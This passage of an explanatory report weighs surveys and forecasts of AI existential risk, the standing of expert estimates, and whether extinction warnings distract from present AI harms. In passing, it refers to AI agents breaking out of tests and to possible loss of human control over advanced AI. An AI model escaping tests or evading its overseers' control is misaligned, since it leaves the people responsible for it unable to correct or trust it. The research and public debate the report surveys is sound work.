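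A bigger worry is that 85 per cent of the researchers didn't reply. If people who fear AI were more likely to reply, the median would be too high. AI Impacts gives good reasons to think this made little difference. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95 per cent of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of very advanced AI also had a median of 5 per cent.

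But if people who can hardly remember thinking about a question give the same answer as everyone else, their expertise probably has little effect on the answer. The median probability researchers gave to "extremely bad" outcomes was 5 per cent in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even though they brought forward their forecast for human-level machines by 13 years between the last two surveys. Many of them may use 5 per cent to mean a small chance they can't rule out.

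Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of the survey's respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. This disproves the claim that hardly anyone who works on AI takes existential risk seriously. The survey is out of date as a forecast, because the respondents had never seen AI agents like those of 2026.

### Why so few researchers name extinction first

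A larger survey, which *Nature* also covered, seems to point the other way. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports how AI researchers answered the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4 per cent of the 3,718 answers mentioned existential risk. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs.

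O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people to take their survey in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses, about 4 per cent. The response rate they give, 7.6 per cent, is higher because it counts everyone who started the survey. People worried about present harms may have been more likely to answer than people worried about extinction, or the reverse, and the survey can't show which.

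The 3 per cent also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Karanam says in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a slightly larger group, 4 per cent, worried about controlling advanced AI or aligning it with human values. Another category, superintelligent or sentient systems, came up in 2 per cent of answers, and disempowerment in 1 per cent. Some answers fell into more than one category, so the four together make up at most about 10 per cent.

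Both surveys could be right about the same people. Someone who thinks AI has a 5 per cent chance of destroying humanity, but is certain to spread lies this year, may name the lies when asked for one worry. Similarly, most people who insure their homes against fire wouldn't name fire as their main worry about them. The research organization Rethink Priorities points out that open questions in surveys of the public show what is on people's minds. A question about extinction, by contrast, makes everyone consider it.

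In the 2023 survey, the two attitudes went together. Grace and colleagues also asked how much concern 11 possible problems deserved over the next 30 years. False information came first, with 86 per cent saying it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and powerful AI with the wrong goals came well down the list. The same researchers gave extinction or disempowerment a median probability of 5 to 10 per cent.

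O'Donovan and colleagues therefore go too far in treating their 3 per cent as a "corrective" to the focus on existential risk. It corrects the impression that AI researchers think about little else, but they never asked how likely extinction was. Among the researchers who think human-level AI is inevitable, 5 per cent worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 per cent of those who don't. Part of the difference in worry seems to come from different expectations about the technology.

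Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked about likelihood and worry in a single study. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds, seeing one another's reasons and revising their answers. They ranked overreliance on AI eighth for worry but twentieth for severity. On average, they put the chance of a catastrophe from AI's dangerous capabilities by 2030 at 21.5 per cent if companies and governments carry on as they are.

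In that figure, "catastrophe" could mean a million deaths or $100 billion of losses, which is less than Hurricane Katrina cost. So an expert could expect several such catastrophes and still think extinction almost impossible.

### Experts and practised forecasters

People who know about AI are not necessarily good at predicting the future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a tournament, held from June to October 2022, that brought together AI experts and "superforecasters", people who have done unusually well at predicting events over short periods. According to the summary by Grace and colleagues, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent.

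The groups are much closer on smaller disasters. In a survey from May and June 2026, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70 per cent. The superforecasters therefore take the risks of AI seriously, but they seem to doubt the steps that lead from a serious accident to human extinction. Marcus says nobody has explained those steps.

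Experts in the same survey estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. The median estimate was 2 per cent if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and remains a capable assistant, and 10 per cent if it progresses quickly and matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. Two people who agree about what AI of a given ability would do could therefore still give estimates that differ by a factor of five, because they expect progress at different speeds.

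| Source | Who answered | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no time limit | 5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 | AI experts | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Experts, assuming slow progress | More than 10% of people killed, by 2100 | 2% |
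| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Experts, assuming rapid progress | More than 10% of people killed, by 2100 | 10% |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | AI experts | A million deaths or $100 billion lost through dangerous capabilities, by 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |

Both superforecasters and experts have underestimated how quickly AI would progress. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* reports that in the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave the advances that later happened an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts gave them 24.6 per cent. The experts did better on this measure, but a fair score must also include advances that didn't happen, because someone who gave every advance a 90 per cent chance would do better still on the ones that did. AI researchers have also made large mistakes. In 2023 they thought AI was more than ten years from having an even chance of solving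 one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous questions in mathematics. Three years later, in November 2026, Understanding AI reported that Alpöge had proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, with Claude.

Superforecasters' low estimate of extinction risk dates from before ChatGPT, so it may not be their view now. They may have learned from their mistakes since then. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80 per cent of the time by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert does.

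### What a probability means without a track record

In September 2026, individual estimates became front-page news. Hubinger put the risk of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10 per cent, referring to future systems. He called the risk from existing models "low" and was worried about ones that might soon improve themselves, according to ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026), which relays the BBC. On 9 September Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", according to Ball.

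Hinton puts the risk at 10 to 20 per cent, but he has told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". Axios lists estimates of 99.99 per cent from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, about 20 per cent from Musk, and 10 to 25 per cent from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. LeCun considers the danger much smaller than that of nuclear war. Some of these people mean only extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of control.

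Hubinger's 10 per cent isn't based on any past frequency, so Loi and colleagues would call it false precision. It measures the strength of his belief. Philosophers often explain such a belief as a willingness to bet. Someone who gives a horse a 10 per cent chance, for example, should think odds of nine to one are fair, but nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out.

Waiting won't settle the matter either, because survival would be weak evidence and nobody would be left to use the much stronger evidence of extinction. Suppose Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10 per cent and a sceptic puts it at 0.1 per cent. If humanity survives the decade, Hubinger will have given that outcome a 90 per cent chance and the sceptic 99.9 per cent. Somebody who initially thought each equally likely to be right should lower their confidence in Hubinger only from 50 to about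 47 per cent.

People can check a forecaster's other predictions. If a forecaster gives many events a 10 per cent chance, about one in ten of them should happen. But someone who is good at forecasting elections and oil prices a year ahead may not be good at forecasting an unprecedented event decades away.

Estimates of small probabilities also depend heavily on how the question is asked. AI Impacts describes an experiment in which researchers listed rare events, such as death by lightning (1 in 300,000), and then had people give the risk of extinction as "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than when people gave percentages. AI Impacts doubts that AI researchers who say 5 per cent really mean something so tiny, because many of their colleagues say 10 or 50 per cent, and those answers would then make no sense. That is a fair reply, but it can't show that 5 per cent is more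 accurate than 1 per cent.

Grace's best argument for asking experts to estimate the risk is that governments have to guess at it anyway. A government that lets companies build more powerful AI is acting as if the risk were small enough to accept, even if no official writes down a number. If the guess is explicit, other people can at least criticize it.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) suggests that inside an AI laboratory, 10 per cent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. The public hears it as an engineer's safety warning, as if Boeing's head of safety had announced a one-in-ten chance that its next aircraft would end in catastrophe. Hubinger can't support his number with the kind of tests and crash records an aircraft engineer could use, but his uncertainty is hardly reassuring, because his job is to make AI safe.

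### Who counts as an expert?

Ball was dismayed that so few journalists questioned where Coxon's and Hubinger's beliefs came from. He thinks the journalists assumed that people who make a technology know best what it will do to the world. Bender has similarly criticized "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". If Ball and Bender are right, knowing how to train a language model doesn't make someone an authority on how governments, economies or armies would respond to a dangerous one.

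This objection applies to some of Carlsmith's six premises more than others. AI researchers are well placed to judge whether people can build very capable systems and how hard it is to make them safe. But his fifth premise, that the damage would grow into permanent disempowerment, depends heavily on what armies, police forces and power companies would do. Suppose an AI researcher is certain of the first four premises and accepts Carlsmith's 95 per cent for the last. The overall probability is then 38 per cent if the fifth premise has a 40 per cent chance of being true, but less than 5 per cent if it has a 5 per cent chance, and the researcher can't determine which is right from expertise in AI.

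Even so, specialists in nuclear and biological risks in the 2022 tournament gave a median of 2 per cent for extinction caused by AI, close to the AI experts' 3 per cent. The groups were small, and people who already worried about extinction may have been more willing to take part. But the result is some evidence against the idea that only engineers who overrate their own work take the possibility seriously.

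Defenders of the insiders reply that insiders know the systems best and are speaking against their own interests. Coxon gave up shares, and Hubinger still works for the company he was describing. Coxon also wrote that executives and senior researchers choose their words "to sound sensible" in the press but express fear in private. If so, their public statements may understate what they believe.

This is good evidence that they are sincere, but they could still be wrong. Anthropic has long presented itself as the company most concerned with safety, so it probably attracts people who were already afraid of AI, and their fear may not come from anything they saw there. LeCun disagrees with them, and he also knows how these systems work.

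Insiders deserve the most trust when they describe their own work. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Hubinger also admitted that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, and that it isn't clear the company is heading towards one. He leads that research, so hardly anyone is in a better position to know. His admission is more useful than his 10 per cent estimate because it doesn't depend on a theory of how wars or governments work.

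O'Donovan and colleagues warn, drawing on the sociology of science, that people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than people one step removed. That is a reason to listen to researchers, and to be suspicious of anyone, inside or outside the companies, who sounds sure.

### Does hearing the argument change people's minds?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, who fell into two camps. One saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other as an agent that people may not be able to control. Only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual name for Bostrom's claim about instrumental goals. The least worried experts knew least about such ideas. They may have worried less because they knew less, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about the subject. If the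 disagreement comes from a difference in knowledge, explaining the argument should reduce it.

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people before and after they heard the case for AI existential risk directly. On 11 March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Kestin, a physicist there, then put objections to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

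They chose from seven ranges for the chance that AI would cause extinction or similar disempowerment, assuming that nobody did much to restrain the companies. The median answer rose from the 40–60 per cent range to the 60–80 per cent range. That overstates the change, because the average rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent and 54 of the 89 didn't change their answer. Twenty-nine raised their answer and six lowered it.

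These people were already far more worried than AI researchers, whose average in 2023 was 16.2 per cent on a similar question without the assumption about restraint. They had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Some of the 40 people who answered only the first survey may have left because they found the talk unconvincing. There was no comparison group, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study.

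Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Ten people are too few to show that expertise makes anyone more sceptical, but the pattern suggests that the argument strongly affects people who are new to it, while those who have heard it before mostly keep their estimates. Kestin and Soares show that the case persuades people willing to listen to it, but not that it is true.

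### Which disagreements are about facts?

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the exact points on which experts disagree. They used several language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, and had two people check the results for 30 speakers. They classified each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition, or a value.

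Optimists and pessimists about existential risk disagreed mostly about forecasts and about what causes what, and rarely about current facts. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree about what today's AI can do. But LeCun expects progress to be gradual and countermeasures to keep pace. He thinks people will have AI assistants that block manipulative messages from other AI systems, much as spam filters block spam. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves, and argues that keeping them safe forever would be like writing the most complicated program in history without a single bug.

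Yampolskiy says that nobody can guarantee permanent safety, while LeCun says that the danger is manageable. Both could be true, since nobody can guarantee that aircraft will never crash, but airlines manage that danger well. The two men differ over whether people would get a second chance after a serious failure. LeCun's gradual improvements could work if they would, but if people couldn't recover from the first serious failure, even a small chance of it would matter a great deal. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, but this doesn't settle the question, because perpetual motion breaks the laws of physics and a safe AI system would not.

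Debates about present or near-term harms are different because they can involve values as well as facts. Koçak and colleagues compared Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion chatbot Replika, with the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman. Huberman accepted Kuyda's evidence that users felt less lonely but doubted that comfort from an artificial companion was the kind of good that mattered, and more data wouldn't resolve that disagreement. Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio agreed that AI will eliminate some jobs, but disagreed about whether the losses would correct themselves and how much disruption is worth accepting.

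The podcast's guests are mostly interested in science and technology, and language models can misread an argument, especially when they have to supply premises the speaker never stated. Koçak and colleagues also compared optimists with pessimists, and someone like Gebru, who is pessimistic about AI companies but dismisses superintelligence, doesn't fit clearly into either group. Her disagreement with Coxon is partly about forecasts and partly about values, because they differ on who deserves protection first.

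Evidence can test forecasts and causal claims. People can watch how quickly AI improves, how often agents break out of tests, and whether their developers catch them in time. It is much harder to test whether humanity could recover from a failure far worse than any so far. An earlier project brought sceptics and worried experts together for months of structured discussion, but Koçak and colleagues note that it produced little agreement.

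## Whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms

Warning about extinction could do harm even if Coxon and Hubinger are right about the danger. Richards and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about what to focus on. A legislature that devotes a session to superintelligence may never get round to a bill on face recognition. This distraction argument is about the effects of the warnings, so researchers can test it without first settling how likely extinction is.

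Swoboda and colleagues gathered versions of the argument from newspapers, blogs and interviews and reconstructed it in a standard form. On this account, talk of existential risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
2. It lets technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while they call for self-regulation.
3. It lets AI companies steer public debate towards future risks.
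4. It leads politicians to write laws for future AI.

If it has these effects, the argument concludes, it distracts people from the harm that AI does today.

For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it reduces action on present harms. The argument holds only if the answer to all three is yes. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, though they accept that some distraction is possible. One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. Most of the paper's examples date from 2023 and 2024.

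### Do warnings make AI companies richer?

Investment and warnings grew together. Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, rose nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion in 2023, the year the pause letter and the extinction statement came out. But Swoboda and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, which is that ChatGPT, released months before either document, both attracted the investment and prompted the warnings.

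Marcus thinks that a decade of "Doomer" talk has, on net, made the leading AI companies wealthier and more powerful, and that investors "toss in billions more" whenever somebody predicts the end of humanity. He gives no figures. A fair test would compare investment after famous warnings with investment after impressive new products. Investors also have a reason to dislike the warnings, because a government that believed them might ban what the companies sell.

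Marcus has a better case about how the companies began. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but the fear of dangerous AI clearly influenced OpenAI's founders. Open Philanthropy, the funder that later employed Carlsmith, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 in the hope of making it safer. Somebody else might have built the same technology anyway. Even if the warnings enriched the companies, it wouldn't follow that they took anything from the victims of present harms.

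Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) makes a different complaint, that exaggerating AI's abilities has encouraged armies and hospitals to use it before it is ready. People who don't know the technology well are then more likely to accept its mistakes. This harm doesn't depend on distraction. The naval patrol that nearly boarded a merchant ship because of a false AI report is an example.

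It is less clear that warnings about extinction produce this kind of trust. A hospital is more likely to buy a diagnostic tool because a salesman says it outperforms doctors than because Hubinger says its successors might kill everyone. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, had 97 Americans read excerpts from articles about catastrophic risks and other major harms from AI. Afterwards, the readers thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence that testing could make it safe, though this part of the experiment had no comparison group.

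### Regulatory capture

In October 2026, Gebru accused AI executives of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. She said that Musk, Altman and Amodei were "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when they should be discussing faulty systems. According to Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she thinks they are lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" to avoid liability under existing laws.

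Fear of extinction could help companies to capture regulators in two ways. They could ask for rules that only large companies can afford to follow, such as the licences for powerful models that Altman proposed to the US Senate in May 2023. Or they could persuade governments that only the companies understand such a dangerous technology well enough to police it. Gebru mainly accuses companies of the second.

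There is good evidence that AI companies try to influence AI regulation. *Time* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken parts of its AI law while Altman was publicly calling for regulation. The industry and its supporters also spent heavily on the 2026 midterms.

It is not clear that AI executives need to talk about extinction to influence policy. Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy executives also had great influence over policy, even though they usually played down the dangers of their products. Executives have this influence because they have money and power. The comparison is imperfect because an AI company may gain from a reputation for building something immensely powerful, while a cigarette company gains nothing from a reputation for causing cancer.

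In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic gave an amended version cautious support. OpenAI's opposition counts against the theory that companies use fear of catastrophe to get expensive rules that keep out smaller rivals, since a company with that aim might have welcomed the bill. The opposition fits Gebru's theory quite well, because a company that prefers self-regulation would talk about danger and resist binding laws.

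Gebru's claim about liability raises the question of whether frightening or humanlike descriptions of AI lead people to excuse the companies that make it. Hou and colleagues asked participants to rank the user, the developer and the AI system by their responsibility for various mishaps. Reading about catastrophe made little or no difference to how much responsibility people gave the developer. The data were about three times as likely if reading had no effect as if it had one, which is moderate evidence for no effect.

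In the main part of the experiment, 718 other people read neutral articles about AI. Some of the articles used humanlike language, such as "how they think", and others described the same systems as mechanisms. The wording made little difference to people's opinions either, including about who was responsible. A single session can't show how years of such language might affect a jury, but so far the evidence doesn't support the worry that it leads people to excuse developers.

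Critics can also turn warnings of extinction against the people who issue them. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* asks why governments allow private companies so much power over the future. In October 2026, former AI researchers told a New York City Council hearing that humanity may lose control. Stan (2026), in *'More likely than not that humanity loses control'*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta could not put a number on the worst-case risk. The industry supposedly benefits from talk of extinction, but here the subject put it in an awkward position. Lobbyists may have more influence when legislators draft a law, however, than they do at a hearing.

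### What companies discuss and what politicians pass

Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence that companies consistently steer debate towards the future. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in February 2024, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called them "unacceptable" and the company took the feature offline. That July, whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using agreements that stopped its staff from warning regulators about safety risks. If this is true, OpenAI was trying to restrict talk of danger rather than encourage it.

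Pichai's apology is weak evidence, because a company in the middle of a scandal can't easily change the subject. A better argument is that spreading fear of extinction would be a risky way to avoid regulation, since people who think AI might kill them are unlikely to want less regulation. Thorstad suggests a company could benefit more subtly, because worrying in public about extinction makes it look responsible and so reduces the pressure over the harm it is already doing. That could happen even if the company never changed the subject.

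Politicians gave present harms plenty of attention in 2023 and 2024. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills about deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks, partly because it did not cover dangers from smaller models. The AI Safety Summit in Britain supports the distraction argument better, because three of its four round-table discussions of risk were about catastrophic dangers. Its organizers replied that a global meeting should deal with global dangers and that other bodies were already working on bias and misinformation.

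But Newsom signed a milder law about the most advanced models in 2025, and by September 2026 Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. So some politicians do legislate for future AI, and warnings about extinction are clearly one reason. Whether this has left the victims of present harms worse off is harder to say, because nobody can observe the bills that would have passed if Coxon had kept quiet.

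Courts have stayed busy with present harms. The group of ChatGPT lawsuits in San Francisco nearly tripled during 2026, and Butterick (2026), in *Big AI to humanity*, counts 142 American copyright cases about generative AI. Butterick, a lawyer who helped to bring the first of those copyright cases, complains that science-fiction scenarios "don't illuminate paths to realistic policy change". But lawsuits are among the last places where any distraction caused by talk of extinction would show, because judges have to deal with the cases people file, whereas legislators choose what to work on.

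### Three experiments with headlines

Two political scientists at the University of Zurich, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), ran the most direct test so far, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited different people for each of three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

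The researchers randomly assigned people to groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the style consistent across topics. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

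Hoes and Gilardi registered their 69 hypotheses in advance, so they could not search the results for a pattern and then claim to have predicted it. Even if none of the hypotheses were true, accepting every result that chance would produce less than 5 per cent of the time would still be expected to produce three or four false alarms. They therefore adjusted the *p*-values upwards to allow for the number of tests. A low adjusted *p*-value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a result.

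The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | less than 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | less than 0.01 |
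| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but they didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in February they increased it. Whatever people had read, they thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

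The exception is the May experiment, in which people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. The adjusted *p*-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. A lower rating is what we would expect if the distraction argument were right, and it is plausible, because a biased hiring program may seem less serious to someone who has just read about the end of humanity.

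The drop didn't appear again in June, when the rating rose slightly. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests the true change in June was probably between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4, so a fall of 0.42 is unlikely. But the two experiments differed. Half the people in the May experiment were British, and each participant rated only one statement of each kind, whereas the Americans in June rated them all. A small effect, or one limited to Britain, is still possible.

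These experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias or misinformation. They are much weaker evidence about institutions. Participants read five headlines once, answered questions straight afterwards, and could rate themselves very worried about every risk, whereas a newspaper with one front page or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose what to cover or fund. Hoes was cautious in AlphaGalileo's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems.

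### News coverage and grants

There is little sign in news coverage that talk of extinction is crowding out present harms. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used an OpenAI model to sort 16,312 English-language articles about AI's negative effects, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. About half (50.6 per cent) mentioned harm to society, such as lost jobs or political deception, and 32.9 per cent mentioned legal problems such as discrimination and invasion of privacy. Only 7.2 per cent mentioned existential risk, though that was more than the 1.9 per cent that mentioned damage to the environment.

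In a test sample, the model put about 15 per cent of the harms in a plainly wrong category, and the researchers couldn't collect articles behind paywalls. But errors of that size are unlikely to explain a gap of seven to one. In a related study of six countries, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), the same researchers found that left-leaning American outlets wrote most about social, economic and environmental risks, and right-leaning ones about malicious use. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) found that three leading American newspapers emphasized AI's current effects over speculation about the future.

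An average over almost three years can hide a few weeks in which extinction filled the front pages, as it did in September 2026. Those weeks may matter more to politicians than the average does. Shares of coverage can also mislead. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts reports into 14 themes, such as child safety and privacy, and finds that the shares of some are rising. One theme's share can rise only if another's falls, even if newspapers are printing more stories about both.

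The amount of attention AI gets isn't fixed either. In *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, Simon reports that about 10 per cent of stories in more than 1,600 English-language news outlets mentioned AI between January 2025 and June 2026, compared with about 2 per cent for climate change. Interest in extinction may lead editors to publish more about AI, which would leave more room for stories about deepfakes and wrongful arrests. The subjects that lose coverage may then be ones unrelated to AI. Richards and colleagues wrote in 2023 that concern about extinction from AI could distract people from climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Simon's figures are consistent with that, but they don't show that AI stories replaced climate stories.

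Funding is easier to measure than attention, but the public figures are incomplete. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade to persuade elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. Their grants helped train people who went on to work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Critics who focus on present harms have never had donors support them on that scale for so long, so they have some reason to feel outspent.

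The critics' funding was growing while they warned that talk of extinction would shrink it. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, the Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute $1.1 million over two years, having given it $1 million over three years in 2021. It also gave Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, up from $570,000 over five. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. Foundations plan grants months ahead, so some of these decisions may predate the surge of interest in extinction.

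Swoboda and colleagues also cite Google searches, in which interest in AI ethics grew or held steady during the same period. Copyright may have been an exception in 2023. Searches for copyright were slightly lower when searches for extinction were higher, after adjusting for general interest in AI.

### Two research fields that seldom meet

Donors, conferences and universities could also keep safety and ethics researchers apart, and each group might then neglect problems that the other understands. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, looked for this separation in 6,442 papers from 12 leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords to label each paper as safety, ethics or a mixture, and mapped which researchers had written together.

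They found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between authors in the same group, and only 9.5 per cent of the papers were mixed. To measure the distance between the fields, they checked whether a chain of five or fewer collaborations connected each safety researcher to each ethics researcher. It did for 16.9 per cent of these pairs, compared with 21.5 per cent when they shuffled the labels at random.

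Roytburg and Miller also warn that the links between the fields depend on a few well-connected people, because the top 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest chains between them. But the figure was still 52.9 per cent with shuffled labels, so most of the concentration arises because a few researchers work with a great many others. The fields are separate, but 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both.

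The study doesn't show that one field grew at the other's expense. It found nearly equal numbers of papers purely on safety (2,874) and purely on ethics (2,959), although two of the 12 conferences specialize in ethics. "Safety" here also includes technical work on making systems robust, much of which has nothing to do with extinction.

The separation between AI safety and AI ethics could still harm policy even if the two fields don't compete for money. A government that took advice from only one field would get an incomplete list of problems, even if nobody had tried to distract it. Roytburg and Miller argue that international reports on AI safety have concentrated on technical control and largely neglected bias, while UNESCO's recommendations on AI ethics don't deal with long-term catastrophe. They suggest joint conferences and shared tests, such as one that checks both whether a model's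 safeguards can be bypassed and whether it treats different groups fairly.

### Do warnings about extinction move people to act?

Some people who fear extinction think talking about it is bad strategy. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that such warnings have failed to mobilize the public and that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead. Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists concerned about AI safety.

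An October 2025 survey tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages, and the person picked the one most likely to make them act, such as by signing a petition, and the one least likely to. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall but came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

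Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay more attention to things they can connect with their own lives. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that a story in which everybody dies has nobody to rescue, so it makes people feel powerless. These explanations are plausible, but the message test can't show which is right.

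The test also forced people to choose, so someone who ranked extinction below jobs may still find it alarming. And choosing a message in a survey is different from signing a petition. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the issue with political action, because many thought retraining was their own responsibility.

Other studies suggest that warnings about extinction can persuade people who pay attention to them. Kestin and Soares report that after Soares's talk at Harvard, 96 per cent of those who completed the second survey agreed that existential risk from AI should be a global priority, but they had chosen to attend. In a pilot study of 100 people by Wilson, after about three minutes on material about catastrophic risks, 79 per cent said they were more concerned and 80 per cent said they were more in favour of federal regulation. These figures are probably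 too high, because people who have just read such material may guess what the researcher hopes to hear.

How writers describe the danger may matter as much as which danger they choose. *if trying to communicate about ai risks make it vivid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends vivid stories about individual people. A grieving parent can tell such a story about a chatbot more easily than anyone can about superintelligence. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the British summit, then rose in August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides linked to chatbots.

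Survey results conflict on the longer trend. Trippenbach and colleagues say that concern about losing control of AI has held steady at around 60 per cent, while the LessWrong post says that it fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years. Both cite the Seismic Foundation's research, so they may be comparing answers to different questions. Neither figure reflects the reaction to Coxon's posts in September 2026. Extinction can clearly get the public's attention now, but it is less certain that it makes people turn out in person. The Effective Altruism Forum version of the LessWrong post points out that disputes over data centres have drawn so many people to town halls that officials had to move meetings outdoors, and that a single small-town dispute can draw a bigger crowd than the largest AI safety protest.

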